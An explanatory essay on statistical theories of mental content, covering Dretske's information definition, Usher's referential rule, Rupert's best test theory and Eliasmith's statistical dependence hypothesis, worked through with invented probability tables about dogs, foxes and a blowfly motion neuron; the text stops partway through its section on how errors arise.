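# Usher's and Eliasmith's Statistical Theories of Content, and Their Application to Artificial Neural Networks

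## The problem of error and the move from certainty to probability

In the philosophy of mind, statistical theories of content try to explain how a brain state can be about something in the world by appealing to causes and to how strongly the state and the thing depend on each other. The psychologist Marius Usher published one such theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). The philosopher Chris Eliasmith had already developed another, in much more neuroscientific detail, in his doctoral thesis, *How Neurons Mean* (2000). On both theories, a brain state refers to whatever it depends on most strongly across many stimuli, so its cause on one occasion does not settle what it is about. Both theories stay close to the way neuroscientists already reason. Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that many researchers follow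 the method of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 recordings and take a structure early in the visual system to represent the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly.

The *vehicle* is the physical state that represents something, such as the firing of a group of neurons. The *referent* is the thing, event or property in the world that the vehicle is about. *Content*, as Eliasmith uses the word, is the set of properties that the vehicle ascribes to its referent. In his example, a thought of the morning star and a thought of the evening star both have Venus as their referent, but the first ascribes to it an appearance at dawn and the second an appearance at dusk. Many other authors, including Artiga and Sebastián, use "content" for what Eliasmith calls the referent.

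Vehicles need not be biological. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a single number. An activation is the number that a unit produces for a given input, or the list of numbers that a layer produces.

Usher and Eliasmith both want a *naturalistic* theory, one that explains aboutness in terms a natural scientist could accept. According to Cohen's *Information and Content*, such a theory can't rely on words like "means", "refers", "true" or "believes", since it has to explain these notions. It must also allow for misrepresentation. Suppose a fox runs across a field at dusk and sets off the group of neurons that normally fires when a certain person sees a dog. The person has mistaken the fox for a dog. A theory of content has to explain why the neurons are about dogs even at that moment, since otherwise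 there would be no mistake, and it can't appeal to what the person had in mind.

The naive causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, cannot explain error. If a fox causes a person's "dog" state, then by this theory the state is about the fox and the person has made no error. Each state also has far too many causes. Eliasmith notes that the light striking the retina helps cause a "dog" state, and so do the dog's ancestors. In *Neurosemantics and categories* (2005), he complains that neuroscientists often adopt this theory without noticing when they show a subject a picture of a dog, find some neurons that fire, and conclude that those neurons represent a dog.

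### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, tried to do better in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He borrowed from communication theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed to measure how much a signal received in one place reveals about conditions in another. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeats the definition at the centre of the book. With R for the signal and S for the condition it concerns, it comes to this:

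R carries the information that S if and only if P(S|R, k) = 1, while P(S|k) < 1.

P(S|R) is the conditional probability of S given R, which is the share of occasions of R on which S also holds. k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Artiga and Sebastián replace it with "background conditions". The second clause rules out anything that was certain before the signal arrived. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if this is certain given the reading. Dretske also requires the connection to be lawful. His thermometer carries information about his own room but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm, because a change in the neighbour's room would not change the reading.

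Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a thing is square and 0.91 probable that it is red, and so carry both pieces of information, but not carry the information that it is square *and* red, because the probability of that could be as low as 0.82. Second, Dretske holds what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A threshold of 0.9 would violate this principle, because two links of 0.91 each, with errors that are independent and never cancel, give a probability of only about 0.83 over the whole chain. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske sees no principled place below 1 at which knowledge would begin.

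In *Probability and information*, a reply printed alongside the Précis, the philosopher Suppes found the first two reasons weak, because people are used to trusting a conclusion less the more premises it rests on, and they expect information to decay as it passes from person to person. The argument about the bag is better, but it concerns knowledge, and a state could be about dogs without putting anyone in a position to *know* that a dog is there.

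If information requires certainty, then information is always true. Dretske accepts this and says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Beliefs, however, can be false. If a brain state were about dogs only because it carried the information that a dog is present, then a dog would have to be present every time the state occurred, and the state could never be wrong.

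The difficulty gets worse when the neurons fire for dogs and occasionally for foxes, because P(dog|R) is then below 1 and R does not carry the information that there is a dog. If nothing else triggers it, R guarantees only that there is a dog *or a fox*. The disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous, is to explain why R represents dogs, and is in error when a fox triggers it, rather than dogs-or-foxes, in which case it is never in error. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) shows how long the list of alternatives can grow. A thermometer with a small hole in the glass may read 10 degrees when the air is at 12. A reading of 10 therefore guarantees only that the glass is sound and the air is at 10 degrees, or that the glass has a hole of a certain size and the air is slightly warmer, and so on for holes of other sizes. The list is longer for eyes and brains,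 which can go wrong in many more ways than a thermometer can.

Dretske's answer was to appeal to a learning period. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting the child's responses, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. This training fixes what the structure is about. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure has occurred without the information it was developed to carry, and the child has a false belief. The usual objection is that the same problem arises within the learning period. Children make mistakes while they learn, as Eliasmith observes, and someone has to separate those mistakes from the correct responses before the training can fix what the structure is about. Cohen adds that there is no principled line between learning and what comes after it, and that on Dretske's account innate states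 could never be wrong, because they are not learned.

The definition is also hard to satisfy in the physical world. Artiga and Sebastián think it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find two states in nature where one makes the other certain. They argue this in general terms, without recordings. But if a neuron fires for dogs and also fires once in a thousand times for no visible reason, its firing does not make the presence of a dog certain. No finite number of recordings could establish that the probability is exactly 1, so no experiment could show that a neuron meets the definition. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, counts noisy processing among the basic principles of neural computation. Suppes had made a similar point about laboratory instruments. Every real particle counter gives some false alarms and misses some particles, and it would be absurd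 to conclude that the experiment yielded no information.

Dretske anticipated this problem. An engineer who calls a voltmeter noiseless assumes that its spring has not weakened and that nobody has tampered with the wires. Dretske called such assumptions *channel conditions* and set the probability of their failing at zero. This helps with faults that somebody can identify and hold fixed, but it does little for what physicists call nonsystematic errors, whose sources nobody can identify. Suppes objects that the whole theory of measurement error developed to deal with those. Ryder raises a different worry, which seems harder to answer. The right channel conditions depend on what is being recognised, since recognising a tuba takes good light and recognising a star takes darkness. Choosing them for a brain state therefore requires already knowing what the state is about, which is what the theory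 was supposed to explain.

### Probabilities in two directions

Once probabilities below 1 can count, it matters a great deal *which* probability one uses. In an invented example, an animal has 1,000 encounters with other animals in a wood, and an electrode records whether one of its cells fires. R stands for the firing.

| Stimulus (S) | Encounters | Times R occurs | Forward, P(R\|S) | Backward, P(S\|R) | Pointwise mutual information |
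|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 bits |
| Fox | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.58 bits |
| Other animal | 600 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −2 bits |

The *forward probability*, P(R|S), is the probability that the cell fires given the stimulus. Of the 100 dogs, 80 set the cell off, so the forward probability for dogs is 0.8. The *backward probability*, P(S|R), is the probability that the stimulus was present given that the cell fired. The cell fired 200 times, 80 of them with a dog present, so the backward probability for dogs is 0.4. Dretske's definition uses the backward probability. The two can rank the same candidates differently. Here, a dog is much more likely than a fox to make the cell fire, but when the cell has fired, the animal is slightly more likely to be a fox, because the wood has three times as many foxes as dogs.

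Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

P(S|R) = P(R|S) × P(S) / P(R)

P(S) is how often the stimulus occurs, and the full set of these frequencies is the *stimulus distribution*. P(R) is how often the cell fires overall. For dogs the rule gives 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4, as in the table. If the animal moves to a suburb with 300 dogs, 100 foxes and 600 others, and the cell does not change, the forward probabilities stay the same, but the backward probability of a dog doubles to 0.8 and that of a fox drops to 0.1. In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses the stimulus distribution. The decoder in *Recurrent interactions can explain the variance in single trial responses*, a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer the stimulus from neural activity, starts by giving every possible stimulus the same probability.

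*Pointwise mutual information* measures how much one particular event raises or lowers the probability of another. It is the logarithm of P(R|S)/P(R). For dogs the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the value is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For the other animals the ratio is 1/4 and the value is −2 bits, because meeting one of them makes the cell *less* likely to fire than usual. The ratio P(S|R)/P(S) always has the same value as P(R|S)/P(R), and for dogs it is 0.4/0.1 = 4.

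*Average mutual information* is the mean of these pointwise values over every combination of stimulus and response, the silences of the cell included, with each combination weighted by how often it occurs:

I(S;R) = Σ P(S,R) × log₂ [P(S,R) / (P(S) × P(R))]

The mutual information between stimulus and response is about 0.21 bits for the cell in the wood, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a cell that either fires or stays silent. It is zero only if stimulus and response are independent. Neuroscientists often report this quantity. For example, *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals* measured how well neural activity identified eight stimuli that were presented equally often. The maximum in that case is 3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 8.

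Dretske had a good objection to using averages in a theory of content. One can average *how much* information two messages carry, he wrote, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. Similarly, the cell's average of 0.21 bits measures how closely its firing is related to the passing animals in general, but does not determine whether the cell is about dogs, foxes or anything else. Pointwise values relate the firing to each kind of animal separately.

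### The strongest dependence

No animal in the table is close to certain given R, but dogs still stand out because a dog makes the cell four times as likely to fire as it is on average. Dretske's successors build on comparisons of this sort. According to Artiga and Sebastián, the newer theories all drop the requirement that P(S|R) = 1, and many of them compare probabilities instead. For Usher, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, regardless of what caused it on a particular occasion. For Eliasmith, neural states get their content from the set of causally related events with the highest statistical dependence on those states under all stimulus conditions.

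A comparison needs no threshold, so Dretske's worry that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary no longer applies. But the theorist must still specify which candidates to compare and which probability to compare them by. Ryder points out that a "tuba" state will correlate more strongly with a tuba at close range in good light than with tubas in general, though nobody would say that the state is about the lighting. The choice of probability matters too, since in the wood example the forward probability picks out dogs and the backward probability picks out foxes.

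The comparison lets Usher explain mistakes as part of how a noisy system normally sorts things into categories, without assuming that anything has broken down. A fox may set off the state one evening. If the state depends more strongly on dogs than on anything else, it is still about dogs, and the person has mistaken the fox for a dog.

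## Usher's rule: the class most likely to have caused the state

Usher's rule consists of two comparisons, one between the classes of things that might set off a state and one between the states that a class of things might set off. Artiga and Sebastián restate it from his 2001 paper. A state Rᵢ represents a class Sᵢ if and only if:

1. P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ) for every other class Sⱼ, and
2. P(Sᵢ|Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ|Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ.

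Condition 1 compares the forward probabilities of different classes for one state. Members of the class that the state represents must be more likely to cause it than members of any other class. Condition 2 compares the backward probabilities of one class given different states. A member of the class must be more likely to be present when this state occurs than when any other state does.

In his comment on Ryder, Usher requires a causal link between a state and the things it represents, as well as a statistical one. Fleas are nearby almost every time a dog is, so a person's "dog" state will occur unusually often in the presence of fleas. But the fleas don't cause the state, so they are not candidates for what it represents.

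### Where the two conditions come from

It may seem odd to use the forward probability for one comparison and the backward probability for the other. The reason is that Usher measures the relation between a state and a class by their pointwise mutual information, which has the same value in either direction:

log [P(R|S) / P(R)] = log [P(S|R) / P(S)]

Let DOG name a state and "dog" the animal. To find out whether DOG depends more strongly on dogs or on foxes, we compare P(DOG|dog)/P(DOG) with P(DOG|fox)/P(DOG). Both fractions have the same denominator, so the one with the larger numerator is larger. Taking logarithms doesn't change which is larger, because a logarithm always increases with the number inside it. We therefore only need to compare P(DOG|dog) with P(DOG|fox), as in condition 1.

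Condition 2 comes from taking dogs as given and asking whether they are more closely related to DOG or to another state, CAT. The second form of the equation is more convenient here, because P(dog) cancels when we compare P(dog|DOG)/P(dog) with P(dog|CAT)/P(dog).

Usher warns against leaving out the denominators "the other way around", when comparing backward probabilities. P(dog) and P(fox) are different numbers, so leaving them out of a comparison between dogs and foxes favors whichever animal is more common. Similarly, comparing two states by their forward probabilities, without accounting for how often each state occurs, favors the more common state.

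Condition 1 prevents DOG from representing foxes merely because foxes sometimes set it off. Condition 2 deals with states that respond too broadly. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a group of neurons, MAMMAL, that responds to mammals of all kinds. They allow that dogs may set it off more reliably than anything else. By condition 1 alone, MAMMAL would then represent dogs. But MAMMAL also fires for cows and cats, so a dog is less likely to be present when MAMMAL fires than when DOG fires. MAMMAL therefore fails condition 2 and does not represent dogs.

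### Dogs, cats and foxes

Suppose an animal has three states, and every encounter with a dog, a cat or a fox sets off exactly one of them. These are the (invented) forward probabilities:

| State | Given a dog | Given a cat | Given a fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CAT | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third state | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose also that foxes are very common, so that of 1,000 encounters, 100 are with dogs, 300 with cats and 600 with foxes. Dogs then cause DOG 80 times, cats 30 times and foxes 300 times, for a total of 410. Foxes cause about 73% of DOG's occurrences and dogs only about 20%.

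DOG still represents dogs. It meets condition 1 because a dog causes it with a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a fox and 0.1 for a cat. It meets condition 2 because a dog is present 20% of the time when DOG occurs, but only 3% when CAT occurs and 5% when the third state occurs. By the same reasoning, CAT represents cats.

The third state represents foxes, because no other animal sets it off as often as foxes do. A fox is also present in 82% of the third state's occurrences, compared with 73% of DOG's and 32% of CAT's. This result is more surprising, since a fox sets off DOG half the time and the third state less than a third of the time. An animal with these states would therefore mistake foxes for dogs more often than it recognised them.

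Both conditions are easier to see at once in a table of pointwise mutual information, in bits:

| State | Dog | Cat | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | 0.96 | −2.04 | 0.29 |
| CAT | −1.89 | 1.11 | −0.89 |
| Third state | −1.14 | −1.14 | 0.45 |

Condition 1 compares entries within a row, and condition 2 compares entries within a column. A state represents a class when their entry is the highest in both its row and its column. The entry for DOG and foxes is positive (0.29), but DOG does not represent foxes because that entry is the highest in neither its row nor its column.

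### Does the rule cope with statistical biases?

*A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* claims in its abstract that its scheme can deal with statistical biases. The abundance of foxes is one such bias. If DOG represented whatever caused it most often, it would represent foxes. Condition 1 avoids this result because it uses only forward probabilities, which don't depend on how many foxes are in the wood.

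Usher gives the example of a vulnerable animal that always expects danger and so raises many false alarms. Critics of statistical theories, including the philosopher Ruth Millikan, have used cases like this to argue that statistics cannot determine what a state is about. Suppose the animal hears 1,000 rustles in the undergrowth, and predators make 20 of them. Its DANGER state occurs for 19 of the 20 predators and for 294 of the 980 harmless rustles, so about 94% of its alarms are false. But a predator triggers DANGER with probability 0.95 and a harmless rustle with probability 0.3, so condition 1 favours predators. Condition 2 does too, because predators make 6% of the rustles that trigger DANGER and less than 1% of the rustles that don't.

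I think this is a good answer to the objection as it stands, but it depends on predators being the more reliable cause of the state. Artiga and Sebastián therefore look for counterexamples in mimicry, where a harmless species may set off the state just as reliably.

Condition 2 is more sensitive to changes in frequency. Suppose most of the dogs leave the wood and cats take their place, so that 1,000 encounters now include 20 dogs, 380 cats and 600 foxes. None of the forward probabilities has changed. DOG now occurs 354 times, 300 of them (85%) because of a fox. The third state still occurs 220 times, 180 of them (82%) because of a fox. A fox is now more probable given DOG than given the third state, so the third state fails condition 2 and no longer represents foxes. DOG doesn't represent them either, because any given dog is still more likely than any given fox to cause it. The animal has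 lost its only representation of foxes, although there are as many foxes as before and it responds to each just as it used to. The claim about biases is therefore true of condition 1 but only partly true of condition 2.

The example also shows that the phrase "most likely to have caused it", which the abstract uses to describe what a concept represents, can mislead. In the wood, the most likely cause of DOG is a fox, but most people would take the phrase to mean that it is a dog. Usher encourages this reading when he writes that the firing of a cell that represents kind K allows one to infer that K is most likely present. That inference is safe if the animals are equally common, since dogs would then cause 57% of DOG's activity, foxes 36% and cats 7%.

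Usher does appeal to conditions of roughly this kind in a footnote, where he answers another of Millikan's objections, that nobody could count all the merely possible situations in which a state might occur. He replies that the theory requires only the order of the probabilities, and that neuroscientists in practice use a neutral context, assuming that situations favouring one candidate balance those favouring another. The point about order is reasonable. Fifty trials with each animal would normally be enough to show that dogs set off DOG more reliably than foxes do, since the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 would be more than three times the typical sampling error. The assumption about balance is harder to justify, because a real environment may consistently favour one candidate, as the wood favours foxes.

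### Classes within classes

So far the candidates have been dogs, cats and foxes. But there are different kinds of dog, and P(DOG|dog) is an average over them:

P(DOG|dog) = Σ P(DOG|kind of dog) × P(kind of dog|dog)

Suppose that 80 of the 100 dogs in the original wood are large and 20 are small. A large dog sets off DOG with a probability of 0.9 and a small one with a probability of 0.4. The average for all dogs is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, as before. But large dogs have a higher forward probability than dogs in general, so if large dogs are a candidate, condition 1 rules out dogs.

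This would happen with other numbers too, because an average can never be higher than the highest of the values that go into it. So for any class there is a narrower class that scores at least as high, and the two are equal only if every kind of dog is equally good at setting off the state. Condition 2 doesn't rule out the narrower class, because it compares states, not classes. A large dog is present on 72 of the 410 occasions when DOG occurs, or about 18%, and on far fewer of the occasions when either of the other states does. DOG therefore meets both conditions for large dogs. One can narrow the class again to large dogs seen from the side, then to large dogs seen from the side at noon, and so on until the state represents only whatever sets it off best.

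The same arithmetic makes the rule effective against the disjunction problem. The class of dogs-or-foxes has 700 members in the wood, and they set off DOG 380 times, which gives a forward probability of 0.54. This is a weighted average of the values for dogs and foxes, so it lies between them, and dogs-or-foxes can never score higher than dogs. Usher gets this result from averaging, whereas Dretske needed a learning period. Philosophers have continued to look for other solutions, and *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020) proposes a causal theory that also uses information theory. Averaging also creates a problem for Usher's rule, because some dogs are better causes of DOG than others, so a narrower class of dogs can score higher than dogs as a whole.

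Narrow classes also prevent MAMMAL from representing mammals if the separate species, such as dogs, cows and cats, are on the list. The probability that a mammal sets off MAMMAL is an average over these species, so for at least one of them the probability is at least as high. Condition 1 requires a strictly higher probability, so even a tie rules out mammals. Condition 2 rules out dogs, so MAMMAL represents neither dogs nor mammals. To get the intended result, one would have to remove the species from the list when asking about MAMMAL and put them back when asking about DOG.

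If small dogs came to make up 90% of the dogs in the wood, P(DOG|dog) would fall to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, which is below the 0.5 for foxes. Condition 1 would then favour foxes over dogs, even though the animal still responded to each kind of dog as before. Condition 1 therefore depends on which kinds of dog are common, though not on how common dogs are compared with foxes.

What a state represents under this rule therefore depends on which classes are compared. In his comment on Ryder, Usher limits the comparison to kinds "known by the network". On one reading, a network knows a kind only when one of its states represents that kind, in which case the rule presupposes what it was supposed to explain. Settling all the pairings together, and accepting any list of classes that pairs off with the network's states, might avoid this circularity but would not single out one list. The three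 states in the example pair off with dogs, cats and foxes, but also with large dogs, cats and foxes.

If knowing a kind means responding to it differently from other things, then the animal also knows large dogs, because it responds to them differently from small ones. Usher remarks that the cells in Ryder's model correspond to items they causally interacted with while learning. This excludes kinds the network has never encountered, but it has encountered large dogs. None of these readings gives a reason to include dogs and exclude large dogs. The abstract claims that the scheme avoids arbitrary criteria, which is true of thresholds, but the list of candidates still needs a justification.

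### Rupert's best test theory

One way to justify the list is to take it from science, as Rupert did in *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999), two years before Usher's paper. His theory concerns terms in a *language of thought*, a hypothetical system of symbols in which thinking takes place. A term's *extension* is the set of things it applies to. Rupert's basic principle is that a term's extension consists of the members of a natural kind K if and only if members of K are more efficient in causing the term than members of any other natural kind.

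He measures efficiency by a success rate:

success rate of K for term t = (times members of K have caused t) / (times members of K have caused any term at all)

If horses have caused a term in a person's mind on 100 occasions, and the term was *t* on 45 of them, the success rate of horses for *t* is 0.45. Rupert stresses that this rate is independent of the proportion of *t*'s occurrences that horses cause. Even if only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts come from meeting a horse, and the rest come from conversation or other thoughts, the success rate of horses may be 99%, because a person who notices a horse nearly always thinks "horse".

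This is close to Usher's condition 1, but Rupert counts only the occasions on which a thing causes some term. Suppose that 50 of the 100 dogs in the wood go unnoticed and cause no state, and that the other 50 cause DOG 40 times. The probability of DOG given a dog is then 0.4, below the 0.5 for foxes, so condition 1 favours foxes. The success rate of dogs is 40/50, or 0.8, so Rupert's theory still favours dogs. Rupert's result seems better, because an animal's thoughts about dogs should not become thoughts about foxes just because dogs hide well. Usher could get the same result by counting only noticed dogs as encounters, but he would need to say so. Otherwise, a dog asleep behind a wall might lower the probability of DOG given a dog.

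Rupert's measure also deals with causes that are always present. A person could not think without a heart, so the heart helps to cause every occurrence of "object". But it also helps to cause every other term, so its success rate for "object" is very low. Pointwise mutual information gives a similar result. If the heart is beating on every occasion, P(R|heart beating) equals P(R), so the value is zero bits for every state.

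Rupert has no counterpart to condition 2. The change in the wood that left the third state without a referent is therefore not a problem for his theory, since foxes are still the animals that set that state off most efficiently. But without condition 2, a "mammal" term that dogs set off slightly more efficiently than any other kind does would seem to refer to dogs. Rupert can avoid this with a provision for near ties. If several kinds have roughly equal success rates, no other kind has a substantially higher rate, and the next kind down has a substantially lower one, then the term applies to all the kinds in the near tie. He has in mind cases like jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A "mammal" term that dogs, cows and tigers set off about equally well would apply to all three. It might not apply to bats, if people usually take them for something else.

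The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has questioned whether either direction of probability should have priority. If food is scarce and chasing the wrong animal does little harm, a predator does best with a high forward probability, meaning a state that rarely misses prey, even if it often occurs by mistake. If the wrong animal might kill it, the predator needs a high backward probability, meaning a state that occurs only when prey is present. Rupert replies that his theory requires only that one kind have a higher success rate than the others. A female that notices or correctly identifies just one in ten males of her own species can still have a term for them, as long as no other kind has a higher rate. He also doubts that human thoughts have such simple harms and benefits, because people can think "horse" without doing anything about it.

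Rupert himself saw the difficulty about narrow classes. He accepts that "stereotypical tigers", those that look more typical than others, are bound to have a higher success rate for "tiger" than tigers in general. He first replies that stereotypical tigers are not a candidate because they are not a natural kind. For Rupert, natural kinds are those that are theoretically useful to the successful sciences that do not explain things in terms of thoughts or meanings. His second reply uses the provision for near ties. Even if stereotypical tigers were a natural kind, their success rate would be close to that of tigers in general, and a term that applies to both groups simply applies to tigers.

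The second reply raises the question of thresholds again. Large dogs scored 0.9 in the wood, dogs in general 0.8 and foxes 0.5, and someone has to decide which of these gaps are substantial. Rupert suggests that standards of statistical significance could settle how far the highest-scoring kind must exceed the others. But significance depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the difference, so even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough encounters.

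The first reply is stronger, and Rupert gives a principled reason for it. A naturalistic theory is meant to relate mental terms to the kinds that the sciences recognise, and no science recognises the kind "horses, or cows on dark nights". He adds that psychologists get better explanations when they assume that mental terms refer to uniform kinds. Rupert argues that even if psychologists could then simply stipulate that "horse" refers to horses, a general theory would still be needed to explain what all the successful assignments of reference have in common.

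The restriction to natural kinds is less secure if kinds can be combined. A referee asked Rupert about a male chimpanzee with a single term for female chimpanzees that are ready to mate. To accommodate this case, Rupert counts the overlap of two or more natural kinds as a natural kind when there is a scientific motive for doing so. He admits that this makes him uncomfortable, because someone could choose kinds whose overlap is a counterexample. Adult male tigers seem to be such a counterexample. Being adult, being male and being a tiger all matter to biology, and their overlap matters to anyone studying how tigers reproduce. If adult males are the best at making people think "tiger", they are a strong candidate for the term's extension, and tigresses and cubs would be included only through the provision for near ties.

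Taking the list from science also leaves out many things people think about. Footballs are not a natural kind, and Usher names "football" among the learned concepts that theories based on biological function have failed to explain. Rupert applies his principle only to simple natural-kind terms that a person acquires without prior intentions about what they should refer to, so he does not offer it as an account of concepts like "football". His most likely example is an infant's term for "object". He expects even "tiger" and "gold" to need further principles, by which a child uses the few terms that already have extensions to give extensions to the rest.

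## Eliasmith's method: inferring the stimulus from the response

Usher and Rupert both start with a list of kinds and ask which one a state fits best. In a laboratory, the experimenter supplies the list by choosing which stimuli to present to the animal. Eliasmith (2005), in *A new perspective on representational problems*, thinks this practice captures only part of the relation between a neuron and the world. He proposes working in the opposite direction, from the response to the stimulus, and bases a theory of content on the measurements this requires.

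### The observer's perspective and the animal's perspective

Eliasmith criticises a practice that follows Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. An experimenter finds a neuron with an electrode and works out where in the visual field a stimulus makes it fire above its resting rate. The experimenter then presents shapes there, such as bars, crosses, spirals and gratings, repeating each one many times because the responses vary. This gives the forward probability of each response given each shape.

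Eliasmith calls this the *observer's perspective*. The observer can observe both the neuron's firing and the stimulus, while the animal has only what comes in through its senses. To take the *animal's perspective*, a researcher starts with the response and works out how probable each stimulus is given that response (the backward probability). Fitzhugh did this with nerve fibres in 1958, inferring the stimulus from a fibre's response alone and using his own knowledge of the stimulus only to check the answer.

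A system's perspective, in this sense, depends only on what information reaches it, so even a single neuron has one. On Eliasmith's view, scientists are still observers, but he asks them to rely only on the information that reaches the animal when they decide what a neuron represents.

Eliasmith's main argument against forward probabilities is that they tell a researcher how to make a frog's neurons fire, whereas the frog has to infer from the firing that there is a bug it can catch. He says that Dretske also takes the observer's perspective, because only an ideal observer who knew the stimulus and all the channel conditions could check that a backward probability was exactly 1.

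The choice of perspective can change what a neuron seems to represent. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey a face turned 45 degrees from the centre, and a neuron that responds to faces fires more strongly. From the observer's perspective, the neuron represents a face at 45 degrees because that is what the experimenter showed. But unusual lighting, or something covering part of the face, might make the neuron fire at a strength that more often occurs with a face at 50 degrees. From the animal's perspective, the neuron then represents that there is a face at 50 degrees, which is slightly wrong.

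This is a good argument against determining a state's content from whatever stimulus is present. It is less effective against a careful use of forward probabilities, because Usher's condition 1 relies on them and still allows a state to be wrong about what is in front of the animal.

### Both directions in one table

Eliasmith admits that he exaggerates the contrast, because both kinds of probability come from the same source. The *joint distribution*, P(S,R), gives the probability of every combination of a stimulus and a response. It is related to the two conditional probabilities as follows:

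P(S,R) = P(R|S) × P(S) = P(S|R) × P(R)

The next table shows an invented joint distribution for a neuron that responds to horizontal motion. Negative velocities represent motion to the left. The counts cover 100 moments, so dividing each count by 100 gives the joint probability.

| Velocity | 0 spikes | 1 spike | 2 spikes | 3 spikes | 4 spikes | Total | Average spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
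| −3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Total | 17 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 17 | 100 | |
| Average velocity | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | | |

An observer reads along a row. At a velocity of 1, the neuron fires three spikes on 9 of 20 occasions, so the forward probability is 0.45. Taking the animal's perspective means reading down a column. Of the 22 occasions with three spikes, 9 have a velocity of 1, so the backward probability is about 0.41.

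The column of totals is the stimulus distribution, and Eliasmith complains that researchers often ignore it. If an experimenter shows the same stimulus over and over, P(S) is 1 for that stimulus, and the table shrinks to a single row. Ideally, each stimulus would occur as often in the experiment as it does in the animal's normal surroundings. Researchers can only estimate these frequencies, but someone who measures forward probabilities needs the same estimates to know the whole relation between stimulus and response. Eliasmith concludes that taking the animal's perspective is no harder than taking the observer's.

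### The blowfly's H1 neuron

His main example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system about four synapses (connections between neurons) from the cells that detect light. Since 1988, Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek have studied how this neuron responds to motion. They tethered a fly and recorded from H1 for long enough to get a good estimate of the joint distribution of the stimulus's velocity and the number of spikes in a short window of time.

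They drew two curves from the same data. The first gives the average number of spikes at each velocity, and the second gives the average velocity for each number of spikes. Eliasmith reports that the first is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, while the second is nearly a straight line. He counts this in favour of the animal's perspective, because a linear relation is much easier to analyse.

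He doesn't explain why the curves have such different shapes, but the invented table shows one way it can happen. In the last column, the average number of spikes rises by 0.9 when the velocity goes from 0 to 1, but by only 0.2 when it goes from 2 to 3. The neuron never fires more than four spikes, and at a velocity of 2 it is already close to that limit. In the bottom row, each extra spike adds about 0.9 to the average velocity, even at the ends. Because very fast motion is rare, only 4 of the 17 occasions with four spikes have a velocity of 3, so the average stays at 1.7.

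The straight line therefore depends on the stimulus distribution as well as on the neuron. If all seven velocities were equally common and the neuron responded to each as before, the S-shaped curve would not change. But the average velocity would rise to about 1.4 for three spikes and 2.2 for four, so the line would bend, with the third spike adding 1.4 and the fourth only 0.9. A relation between spikes and velocity that is simple in one experiment may therefore not be simple in the fly's normal life. This weakens the argument from simplicity, but not the argument that an animal has to work from its responses.

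### The statistical dependence hypothesis

Two points from this discussion lead to Eliasmith's theory of content. One is that the joint distribution contains everything there is to know about the statistical relation between a stimulus and a response. The other is that researchers, whichever perspective they take, say that a neuron represents something its responses depend on. A representation stands in for something, and a neuron can best stand in for whatever it depends on most. He therefore proposes the *statistical dependence hypothesis*:

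The causes that matter for the content of a vehicle are those on which its responses depend most strongly under all stimulus conditions.

The word "responses" is plural because the hypothesis concerns how a neuron, or a group of neurons, responds across the whole range of stimuli. Eliasmith thinks it is misleading to call neurons "detectors", which suggests that they only indicate whether an edge is present. Their responses vary by degree, and similar stimuli produce similar responses. The strength of the dependence between stimuli and responses measures how precise the representation is. If nearly every change in a dog's position changes the firing of certain neurons in a predictable way, those neurons represent its position precisely.

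A second claim, which he calls a corollary, concerns a single occasion:

A vehicle's referent on a particular occasion is the cause it depends on most strongly under that occasion's stimulus conditions.

The main hypothesis in Eliasmith's chapter on neurosemantics also determines a referent, the one the vehicle has in general. Eliasmith adds that the relevant causes must lie outside the nervous system.

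### How a mismatch produces an error

The two claims can be applied together to the fly neuron H1. Over all stimulus conditions, H1's firing depends most strongly on horizontal velocity. When something moves past the fly, that thing is the referent of the firing, and the content is that there is motion at a certain velocity.

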